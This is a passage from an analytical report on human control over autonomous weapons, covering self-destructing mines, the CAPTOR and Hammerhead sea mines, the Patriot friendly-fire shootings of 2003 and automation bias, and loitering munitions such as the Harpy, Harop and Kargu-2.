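It is less clear whether the mines would have met the later 10% limit. The duds from the one sector are well below it. But if each of the other six sectors had contained as many, the total would have been 13,839, or nearly 12% of all the mines used, and nobody knows how many more duds lay in Iraq. The limit of one in a thousand after 120 days is even harder to check, since a dud on the ground may or may not have a working battery. Clearance workers also thought they had seen some mines explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat, and a dead battery would not prevent such explosions.

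Tests at a proving ground gave a much better result. Over 14 years, the Pentagon's mine office tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines and reported that none remained live. According to Army manuals, however, the mines are less reliable on sand, vegetation, hillsides, snow and hard surfaces. The auditors also cited failures in other tests. In a trial of the Volcano system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, though only one was identified as a hazardous dud.

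American bomb disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching mines that should have destroyed themselves within 15 days. A former Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch that many officers had privately said they would never use scatterable mines where their own troops had to operate, even if the mines were designed to self-destruct.

An automatic limit on an autonomous weapon would need the same scrutiny. The earlier calculation assumed that the cap of two engagements always worked, but a real cap would sometimes fail. If it failed in 2% of weapons, a fleet of 500 would include about ten with no working cap, and nobody would know which ones. A stop command could back up the cap in those ten, provided the link didn't depend on the same faulty part.

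### From the contact mine to the CAPTOR

Sea mines became selective long before diplomats discussed autonomous weapons. The US Navy's CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", is a mine from the 1970s that contains a homing torpedo. The National Academies describe it as a moored weapon for use against fast, deep-diving submarines. Aircraft or submarines laid it, after which, according to the VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page by navy veterans, it worked in this order:

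1. The mine listens for passing vessels with passive sonar, which makes no sound of its own.
2. A computer compares what it hears with stored acoustic signatures and distinguishes submarines from surface ships.
3. If the sound matches an enemy submarine, the capsule releases the torpedo.
4. The torpedo follows the sound until it hits the hull.

The CAPTOR mine is fully an autonomous weapon, since it has a target profile and searches for targets. It can attack at most once. But its users could not update the signatures after laying it, as UNIDIR points out, and no human took part in the decision to attack. UNIDIR asked whether the mine's limited mobility was one reason it had caused so little concern about human control. Another likely reason is that it targets submarines. Few civilians travel in them, so a mine that reliably ignores surface ships puts hardly any civilians at risk. That reliability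 would also matter under the San Remo rule on notification, since a mine that can detonate only against military objectives does not have to be announced.

The Navy withdrew the CAPTOR in 2001, according to Seapower's *Navy Is Pushing Advances in Offensive Mine Warfare*, and in 2018 began work on a successor called Hammerhead. The US Navy (2025) still listed it as in development in May 2025. Marine Technology Reporter (2024) gives Hammerhead's torpedo a range of at least six miles. A torpedo with that range could reach targets anywhere within about 110 square miles, while a contact mine threatens only ships that touch it.

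Hammerhead will have remote control, which the CAPTOR lacked. Marine Technology Reporter concludes that the Navy could therefore legally lay it in peacetime. That may be true on the high seas, but Nasu and Letts note that a mine placed in another state's territorial waters without its consent violates that state's sovereignty. The main benefit for human control is that the mine can be laid without being activated. A commander could leave it dormant for months and arm it only if war breaks out, with up-to-date knowledge of who is sailing in the area. Disarming it again would require a signal to reach it under water.

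### Why water limits reporting and recall

Seawater absorbs radio waves, so a submerged weapon cannot use an ordinary radio link or satellite navigation. An aerial drone may lose its link to enemy jamming, but under water there may be no link even without interference. Sound travels much farther than radio under water, but at only about 1,500 metres per second. A report from a vehicle 15 kilometres away therefore takes about 10 seconds to arrive and the reply another 10, not counting the time the operator needs to think. Sound also carries far less data than radio, so an operator might learn that the vehicle has detected something but not receive the raw sensor data that Boulanin and colleagues consider necessary for supervision.

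An underwater vehicle can come up and raise an antenna to communicate, but this makes it easier to find. Some torpedoes have a control wire, and in 2020, according to Nasu and Letts, most uncrewed vehicles were still tethered to a surface ship and under remote control. But a tether limits how far a vehicle can go.

Navies may not want a link. UNIDIR distinguishes between whether communication is possible and whether it is desirable. A silent vehicle is harder to detect, disrupt or take over, but its commander cannot update the mission, check whether the vehicle is working or signal that the war is over. Stealth and endurance are the main military attractions of these vehicles, so better modems alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

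Armed vehicles of this kind are now close to service. In September 2026 Britain and the United States fired a Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo from *Excalibur*, a 12-metre British uncrewed submarine. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) describes it as the first torpedo launch by either country from an uncrewed undersea vessel. Officials said the trial had validated the torpedo's mechanical, electrical and software integration, which is different from letting the vehicle pick its own target. If a person chose the target and ordered the shot, *Excalibur* was not acting as an autonomous weapon. The next phase will use another vehicle, Anduril's Dive-XL, and deal with command and control. Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* presents the firing as a sign that allied navies want such vehicles for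 attack as well as surveillance.

Uncrewed vehicles can also lay mines. The US Navy has said that its large uncrewed submarine, Orca, could deploy MEDUSA, an expendable underwater drone that lays mines. The last person to make a decision might then do so weeks before the explosion and hundreds of miles away.

### Mines as a precedent for weapons that move and search

The San Remo Manual does not require missiles to self-destruct. According to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's commentary, this is because the participants in its drafting felt that a missile travels too fast for a commander to reconsider after launch. That reason does not apply to a weapon that searches for hours, because its commander has plenty of time to reconsider. By the participants' reasoning, such a weapon is more like a mine than a missile, even though it flies or swims.

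The Hague rule on drifting mines is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it depends on when control ends. If control means a working communications link, a submerged vehicle loses it on diving and would have to be harmless an hour later, which would rule out most of the missions navies have in mind. If control means that the weapon is still operating within its mission parameters, the one-hour limit might never start to run. A workable modern version could count the time from the last successful contact. For example, a vehicle might have to come up every six hours and disable its weapons if it received no permission to continue. An order to stop would then take effect within six hours, however long the mission lasted.

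The torpedo rule raises a similar difficulty. It is easy to tell when a straight-running torpedo has missed, but Nasu and Letts doubt that anyone could say when a self-guiding vehicle has missed its target or completed its run, since it can turn round and try again. They expect states to treat single-use vehicles as torpedoes and recoverable ones as something else, although a recoverable vehicle can be just as dangerous to innocent ships. They are also unsure whether the rules on mines cover a vehicle with built-in explosives. If states classed armed vehicles as warships, neither the torpedo rule nor the mine rules would apply to the vehicles themselves.

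Other parts of the law of mines work only because mines stay put. Soldiers can fence a minefield, and a navy can announce a danger zone at sea and clear it after the war. A notice for a weapon that roams would have to cover every place it might reach. A vehicle moving at only three knots could be anywhere within 72 nautical miles of its starting point after a day, an area of more than 16,000 square nautical miles. Merchant ships could hardly avoid all of that. UNIDIR cautions that the most strategic parts of the sea, such as the Red Sea, are crowded or contested, which counters the usual reply that the sea is nearly empty.

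The 1907 and 1996 mine rules also set no limit on the number of engagements. A mine destroys itself in its one attack, so limiting its lifetime is enough to bound the harm. A vehicle carrying several torpedoes needs a limit on engagements as well.

Mines are an awkward precedent for relying on automatic limits instead of human intervention when the targets are people. A year after the 1996 protocol set its failure rates, states adopted the Ottawa Convention, which bans all anti-personnel mines, even those that self-destruct on time. Most of the world's states joined, but support has since weakened. The Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* notes that several eastern European countries have taken or are considering steps to withdraw, and treats this as evidence that military usefulness can outweigh humanitarian limits.

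## Air defence: the Patriot shootings of 2003 and the seconds available to intervene

In the first two weeks of the Iraq war of 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Trained crews were at their screens both times. Unlike a crew that lays a mine and usually leaves it behind, an air defence crew sits at a console while its weapon is running, sees what the radar has found and can stop an engagement. If supervision after activation gives people control over any autonomous weapon, it ought to do so in air defence.

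### From radar track to launch

The US Army has used the Patriot since the early 1980s, and now relies on it against aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. A battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a control station, where two soldiers sit side by side in a compartment on a truck. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. An engagement runs as follows:

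1. The radar detects an object, and the computer starts a track, a running record of its position and movement.
2. The computer classifies the track by its flight profile and other characteristics, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.
3. The battery sends a coded radio query called IFF, for "identification friend or foe". The transponder of a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.
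4. A symbol for the track appears on the operators' screens. For a ballistic missile, the screen also displays where it came from and where it will probably land.
5. An operator authorizes the launch, or the computer launches by itself.
6. The interceptor flies to the target. An operator can still abort it on the way.

The fifth step depends on the operating mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years, explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Patriot is an autonomous weapon only in automatic mode. The two modes are adjacent levels on a ten-level scale of automation that Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, took from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level five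 the computer acts if the operator approves, and at level six it gives the operator a limited time to veto. If the crew has not decided in time, a semi-automatic Patriot lets the target through, while an automatic one fires at it.

A crew has several ways to prevent an engagement. A hold-fire order forbids new launches and, where the weapon allows it, requires operators to abort interceptors already in the air. Operators can also switch to semi-automatic mode, or put the launchers on standby while the radar and computer keep working. Standby effectively deactivates the weapon, but a single order reverses it.

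The symbol on the screen shows the computer's conclusion but little of the evidence for it. Operators could press a tab for more data, including whether an object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Texas television station by a reporter who had accompanied a Patriot unit. Checking the computer's conclusion therefore takes an extra step, which uses some of the time available.

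Engineers adapted the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Automatic mode suited the Patriot less well because the Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. When the Army first fielded the Patriot, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles with apparent success, although critics have disputed how many they hit.

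### How many seconds a crew has

If a radar detects a missile 20 km away, the missile arrives in about 67 seconds at 300 metres per second, or 20 seconds at 1,000 metres per second. The crew has only part of that time. For illustration, assume that the computer needs 5 seconds to track and classify the missile, and that the interceptor flies for 3 seconds and must hit the missile at least 3 km away.

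| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives after | 67 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Comes within 3 km after | 57 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Latest moment to launch | 54 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Time left for the crew after classification | 49 seconds | 9 seconds |

With 49 seconds, operators can check the track data, spend 20 seconds asking the command post about friendly aircraft, and still have time to decide, but 9 seconds is too short to consult the command post. The faster missile flies a little over three times as fast, but it leaves the crew less than a fifth of the time, because the computer and the interceptor take the same 8 seconds in both cases. After launch, the crew can abort only during the interceptor's 3 seconds of flight.

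Detecting the missile earlier gives the crew more time, but the gain is smaller against faster missiles. Another 10 km of detection range adds 33 seconds against the slower missile and only 10 against the faster one.

The Phalanx gun, which protects a ship at close range, leaves much less time. If it detects a missile at 5 km and opens fire at 1.5 km (again assumed figures), the crew has under 12 seconds before the first shot against the slower missile and 3.5 seconds against the faster one. Nobody can identify a target, consult a superior and approve the shot in 3.5 seconds. The crew controls the gun mostly beforehand, by deciding when to put it in automatic mode and by keeping friendly aircraft away from it.

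A stop command is still useful on the Phalanx, mainly for protecting slow friendly aircraft. A helicopter approaching at 50 metres per second would take 70 seconds to cover the same 3.5 km, which is long enough for an attentive sailor to notice it and hold fire. A friendly jet might approach too fast for the sailor to intervene.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was just below 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry.

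The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did.

Both pieces of evidence were wrong. The criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide and were so broad that a jet descending to land met them. The board thought this target profile should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

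The Tornado did not respond to the IFF query because its encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The board suspected that this was partly because of the battery's poor communications. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

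Sources disagree on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. The board believed that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals. The British figure deserves more weight because the board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing while discussing ballistic missiles.

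The battery's mode is also uncertain. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests that somebody authorized the shot. Hawley links both shootings to automatic mode and writes that the system could "remain" in it afterwards. The crew either approved the mistaken shot in semi-automatic mode or failed to veto it in automatic mode. The launchers were ready to fire in either case, because units began keeping launchers on standby only after this incident.

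The two soldiers in the control station were best placed to prevent the launch. Battalion headquarters might have intervened if it had recognized the aircraft in time, but the soldiers did not need its approval to fire in self-defence. The Tornado's crew could have followed a procedure for aircraft without working IFF, but they did not know theirs had failed.

The soldiers fired because they could see no reason not to, and their training discouraged them from looking for one. The Ministry of Defence found that training had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board thought they would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a fuller picture of the air traffic around them.

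*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. American officials attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, most of which concerned how the Patriot worked and how the Army used it. A working transponder would have prevented this shooting, but the overly broad profile would still have endangered the next aircraft whose transponder failed.

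### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby and leave the computers in automatic mode. The Patriot could then find and classify targets, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

Ten days later, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the battalion command post designated it as one. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the battery and the unit it was defending were the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they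 were all detecting the same hostile missile".

The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at the command post, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Two interceptors launched, and Lieutenant Nathan White died in the F/A-18.

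The order in effect activated the system, though the person who gave it thought they were only preparing it. Commanders had added the standby rule to give people time to think, but in practice it combined the decisions to get ready and to fire into one order. Semi-automatic mode would have kept the two decisions separate.

Central Command and Hawley give different accounts of what the radar had detected. According to Central Command, the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference had created a false track, and there was nothing at the reported position. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and detected the F/A-18 instead.

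Whether a check would have helped depends on which account is right. If the radar was tracking a jet, its speed should have exposed the error, but a false track might have produced data like a missile's and made the crew more confident. Sources told Riggs that the missiles were leaving the launchers before anyone could look at the speed data. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so investigators could hardly reconstruct what the screens displayed.

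The time available is also known only roughly. The command post believed that impact was seconds away. In NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, White's father recounted that after the launch White saw two flashes and tried to evade the missiles, which destroyed his aircraft in less than 10 seconds. Anyone who wanted to abort the interceptors had to recognize the mistake and act within that time.

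In principle, the tactical director could have prevented the shooting by withholding the order, and either the director or the battery's crew could have prevented it by first making sure that the battery was in semi-automatic mode. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not terminating the engagement after launch, because it judged that there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this unfair and a clear case of hindsight bias, and doubted that the launch crew knew they had hit an F/A-18. Central Command found that soldiers had violated procedures for obtaining launch status, according to NBC News, but a spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

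Two other episodes suggest that Patriot crews could avoid mistaken launches when they had more time or a recent reason to doubt the system. About 100 miles to the south, Riggs's sources said, another battery's screen showed White's wingman as a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but it was farther from the front and had more time, so its officers waited to examine the flight data. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire alone, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The supposed missiles were probably friendly aircraft. Both accounts rest on unnamed Army sources.

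### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. Hawley's 2007 study associates it with poor monitoring and uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendations. Loss of vigilance is the decline in attention during long periods of uneventful monitoring. Major General Michael Vane, who in 2004 asked Hawley's laboratory to examine the shootings, described a crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

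Inattention and automation bias call for different remedies. A loud alarm may help an inattentive operator, but it won't help one who believes a false alarm. The Patriot crews noticed the symbols on their screens and acted on them quickly, so automation bias explains the shootings better than inattention does. Vigilance in a broader sense still matters, because operators also have to keep track of the friendly aircraft around them. Operators who have only been monitoring must work out again where those aircraft are in the minute when they need to know.

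Automation bias does not fully explain the F/A-18 shooting either. The crew that shot down White knew the system could show false tracks. Riggs had seen the same battalion struggle with false missile tracks for weeks before the invasion. Once, a contractor ran into the command post shouting at soldiers not to shoot, and the soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. But the symbol on 2 April reportedly looked unlike any false track the crew had seen, and other batteries seemed to confirm it. Agreement between batteries is weaker evidence than it appears if they run the same software, pass tracks to one another or are affected by the same interference.

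Friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that the computer's warnings were also less reliable than crews had reason to think. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 9 ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition sorties. If the computer had misclassified only one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and 9 real ones. About four alarms in five would then have been false, even with 99.9% of friendly sorties classified correctly. At one error in 10,000 sorties, nearly a third of the alarms would still have been false. In the war itself, 2 of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

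The crews' trust in the machine reflected how the Army had prepared them. Tests before the war had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but according to Hawley, training and procedures did not take this into account. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the invasion, and Riggs cites an internal briefing in which the Army acknowledged that units in Kuwait never heard about it. After 1991 the Army had shortened crews' training and put less experienced soldiers at the consoles. Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. *Machine Failing* (2024) includes the Patriot shootings among four cases meant to show how flaws in software development and acquisition contribute to military accidents.

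A formal power to intervene can therefore have little effect. American air defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that Hawley says nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered it met as long as there was "a warm body" at the control station. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and he doubts that even good training can make people reliable supervisors of such a system. Laboratory and field experiments have since tested whether it can.

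### What changed afterwards

The most immediate and far-reaching change came after the second shooting, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved the engagement. This protected aircraft, but Hawley argues that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such approval and that the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the war. No further Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have weakened missile defence. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

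The Army later replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby with a control called Weapon Safe. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that while Weapon Safe is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. This prevents a repeat of the tactical director's unintended launch, because readying a launcher no longer fires it. It does less to prevent errors like the Tornado shooting, because a crew that believes the symbol on the screen will consent.

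A larger team with better information might help with that. The Army tried out a battalion-level fire coordination centre, which would move engagement decisions from "two people inside a van" to such a team, and it updated the software. But in tests of the new arrangement in 2006, Hawley's group still saw friendly-fire incidents, and conditions likely to cause them, far too often. The unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard.

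Training improved more in content than in length. Instructors added situations like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classification before accepting it. Hawley thought the most important change was perhaps the admission that the system is not always right. But soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient, and after a later operational test the Pentagon's chief tester concluded that the Patriot needed more expertise than Army training provided. The display took longer to change. Defense News' *Raytheon’s new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less ‘Pong’* (2018) described a planned redesign as the display's first new look in decades.

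Britain concentrated on the aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command called for every aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and for the Tornado to warn its crew of every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft as well as more operator control over the Patriot. Unlike a second look by the Patriot crew, the IFF measures and the corridors take up no time during an engagement.

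### Would a slower Patriot have let missiles through?

The best argument for automatic mode is that it worked against ballistic missiles, the threat it was meant for. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the nine missiles caused casualties or damage. Commanders feared chemical warheads, and one interception on the first day of the war reportedly protected a base with 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. If crews had stopped to discuss each symbol on their screens, one of those missiles might have landed.

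Hawley accepts this despite his criticism. He thinks operators who insist on approving each shot would be overwhelmed by many ballistic missiles at once, and that too little trust in the machine can be as harmful as too much. The need for speed is also why the American directive treats some defensive systems specially, and Singapore has cited air defence in the Geneva talks.

But the argument applies less well to the Tornado, which was not a ballistic missile and which the computer did not classify as one. If the crew had a minute, they could have spent part of it waiting to see whether the track changed. Waiting would have carried some risk, because a real anti-radiation missile would have come closer and left less time for a second shot if the first missed. The risk was still worth taking, because there were thousands of friendly aircraft in the sky for every enemy missile. The F/A-18 is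 a harder case, since the crew thought they were seconds from being hit and had been told to expect chemical attack.

Automatic mode also does not help with threats that the radar misses. *Patriot missiles shield Arabian Peninsula* (Stutz, 2003), an Army news report, mentions one missile that flew in beneath the radar and injured two people in Kuwait City.

The choice between speed and caution is also partly avoidable. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would have reduced the danger to the Tornado without slowing the response to a ballistic missile. Setting this limit in advance could have done more than a stop command, because it would have kept the misleading symbol off the screen. However, narrower criteria could exclude an enemy weapon that planners did not expect.

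### Missile and drone defence in 2025 and 2026

On 23 June 2025, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an American-run air base in Qatar. U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) says American and Qatari Patriots defeated the attack without casualties among either country's personnel. According to General Dan Caine's account in The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid*, about 44 soldiers in two batteries carried out the American part of the defence, and the oldest was a 28-year-old captain.

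A high degree of automation makes most sense in this kind of attack. The missiles were fast and arrived together, and the defenders had warning. Most people had already left the base, and satellite images indicated that aircraft had left too. With few friendly aircraft around, misclassifying a target was much less likely to kill anyone than in 2003. The result is therefore good evidence that Patriots can handle a salvo, but weak evidence that crews can now tell friend from enemy in crowded airspace.

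The 2026 war with Iran was another such test, with drones, missiles and friendly aircraft in the air together. In March, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. Central Command at first blamed Kuwaiti air defences without specifying the weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected instead. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reported that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, during an Iranian drone and missile attack. The pilot survived. The Pentagon has since replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

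If the suspicion about the Kuwaiti fighter is correct, aircraft fired the shots in both cases, so a ground battery's automatic mode caused neither loss. The losses show that leaving the decision to a person does not by itself prevent misidentification. A pilot may be able to see the target, which a Patriot crew in a windowless compartment cannot do, but can still misidentify it when expecting an attack.

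A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 400 seconds to cover 20 km, so a crew facing one has several minutes to identify it, consult others and decide. If 40 arrive together, the crew has an average of 10 seconds for each, about as long as for the single fast missile in the earlier example. Letting some through is dangerous. In one attack in 2026, drones struck the main passenger terminal at Kuwait's international airport and injured several people, according to JNS's *US forces down Iranian missiles and drones across Gulf region*.

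A crew could save time by approving drones in groups, but a friendly aircraft wrongly included in a group would get no separate check. In 2005 the Defense Science Board expected that Patriot crews would one day have to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time, and wanted them to have more control over the system's major actions. A single switch between automatic and semi-automatic modes is poorly suited to a raid that combines the two. Crews would do better if the system automatically engaged only tracks that behave like ballistic missiles and required explicit consent for everything slower, provided there are enough operators to give that consent in time.

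## Loitering munitions and attack drones: with a link, without one, and when it is jammed

Unlike a Patriot crew, which sits close to its weapon, the operator of a loitering munition may be hundreds of kilometres away from it for hours, so nobody can stop it unless a radio or satellite link reaches it. Two Israeli munitions, the Harpy and the Harop, come from the same maker and can fly for about the same length of time. The Harpy finds and attacks radars by itself, while the Harop sends video over a link to an operator who picks the target and can call off the attack.

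### The Harpy and the Harop

Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defence radars, and other buyers have included China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a study of 24 such weapons, describe roughly this sequence:

1. The crew programs a loitering area and the frequency bands of the radars it wants to destroy, and launches the Harpy.
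2. The Harpy flies to the area along a preset route or by satellite navigation.
3. It circles there and listens for radar signals in those bands.
4. When it detects one, it homes in on the source and destroys it, along with itself.

The crew decides to destroy any matching radar in the area, and the Harpy selects which one. *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent" and lists no way to call it off. IAI advertises on its website that crews can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location, so they may activate it without knowing whether there is a radar in the area.

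Scharre, comparing radar-hunting weapons, put the Harpy's endurance at more than two and a half hours. Bode and Watts put it at nine hours, as does Palladyne AI, a vendor that lists the weapon. If the longer figure is right, the Harpy has more than three times as long to make a mistaken attack.

The Harpy breaks off an attack only if the radar shuts down, in which case it returns to its loitering pattern and waits for another signal. Only the enemy soldiers operating the radar can therefore stop the engagement. A shutdown still suits the attacker, since a radar that stays off for nine hours is no use to the defenders, but this does not protect civilians sheltering beside a radar that is still on.

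Some Harpys may have a link. Bode and Watts cite a communication range of 200 km and a datalink upgrade from the early 2000s that let people designate targets remotely. They could not verify when users operate the Harpy in each mode.

The Harop, unveiled in 2009, carries a day and night camera. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) gives it nine hours of endurance and describes remote human supervision and the option to abort. An older article by FlightGlobal gave six hours and described a satellite link that lets the operator select targets throughout the flight. Bode and Watts identify four points at which people can exercise control:

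- They choose the area where the munition will loiter.
- They can change its route on the way there or move it to another area.
- They inspect a target on video before authorizing the attack.
- They can abort the attack if the situation changes.

According to Airforce Technology, the Harop goes back to loitering after an abort and can attack again later. The attacker therefore loses some time and fuel by aborting, but keeps the weapon. This makes it easier for an operator to hesitate than it was for the Patriot crews, who thought a missile was about to hit them.

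Used this way, the Harop is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selects each target. The video ends at impact, so it cannot show what the munition hit. Airforce Technology notes that a second aircraft can inspect the damage.

In its brochure, IAI also advertises the Harop as immune to satellite navigation jamming. This helps the munition determine its position but does not protect the link that carries the video and the abort command. Many reports of drones that "resist jamming" in Ukraine likewise concern only navigation.

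The choice between the two arrangements can be a matter of settings. IAI sells a smaller munition that has both a radar seeker and a camera and can fly for at least 80 minutes. It offers the weapon with a person in the loop or, as an option, with fully autonomous operation. Makers advertise an abort function for most of the munitions that Bode and Watts examined, and generally present them as needing human approval to attack. Bode and Watts nevertheless concluded that many appear to have a latent ability to select and strike targets on their own. Their evidence is largely sales material, which is a better guide to what a weapon can do than to how soldiers use it.

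### What the Block IV Tomahawk reports, and who redirects it

People choose the targets of the American Tomahawk cruise missile. Block IV, a version that entered service in 2004, added a two-way satellite link. The missile can send back data on its condition and an image from an onboard camera, and controllers can redirect it to one of 15 alternative targets stored before launch or to new coordinates. It can also circle while they decide.

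A Tomahawk takes about an hour and 50 minutes to fly 1,600 km at 880 km/h, so a commander has time to learn that a building is empty or that another strike has already destroyed it. The San Remo Manual considered missiles too fast for a commander to reconsider after launch, which is no longer true of the Tomahawk.

Retargeting is the clearest case of a parameter change in flight. The people who order it may have had only minutes to study a target that planners would normally examine for days. The 15 stored alternative targets reduce this problem because planners can assess them before launch. Sending new coordinates during flight is more flexible but leaves less time to assess the target.

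| | Harpy | Harop | Block IV Tomahawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the individual target | The weapon, from radar signals | An operator, from video | Planners before launch, or controllers in flight |
| Time in the air | Up to 9 hours | Up to 9 hours | About 2 hours at full range |
| What people learn during the flight | IAI advertises no reporting | Live video until impact | Status reports and camera images |
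| What people can change | Nothing that IAI advertises | Route, target and timing; abort | Target and timing |

Of these weapons, only the Harpy is autonomous, and its maker advertises the least control after launch. The Tomahawk shows that a long-range weapon with no crew on board can still be controlled after launch. A satellite link could in principle carry a stop order to a munition that selects its own targets.

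### What the UN panel reported about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a 7 kg Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. It can fly for 30 minutes at a range of up to 10 km. In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts on Libya described an offensive a year earlier against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. It added that users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the ICRC's website, reproduces the passage.

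Newspapers reported this as possibly the first time autonomous weapons had hunted people. The panel did not establish that:

- It did not state that a Kargu-2 had selected and attacked a target alone. That the drones could attack without a link does not show that the link was off.
- It did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone, as Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out. The panel did mention "significant casualties", but the grammar of the passage ties them to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, and some press accounts applied them to the troops in general.
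- It did not separate the effects of the drones from those of the howitzers and rocket launchers used in the same offensive.

The manufacturer, STM, denied the story. Its chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. But Bode and Watts found that STM had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes, and dropped the word "autonomous" from its description of the weapon after the panel's report. They think STM probably changed only the wording, not the technology. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy before 2021 and to play it down afterwards, so neither its advertising nor its denial is enough to establish what happened.

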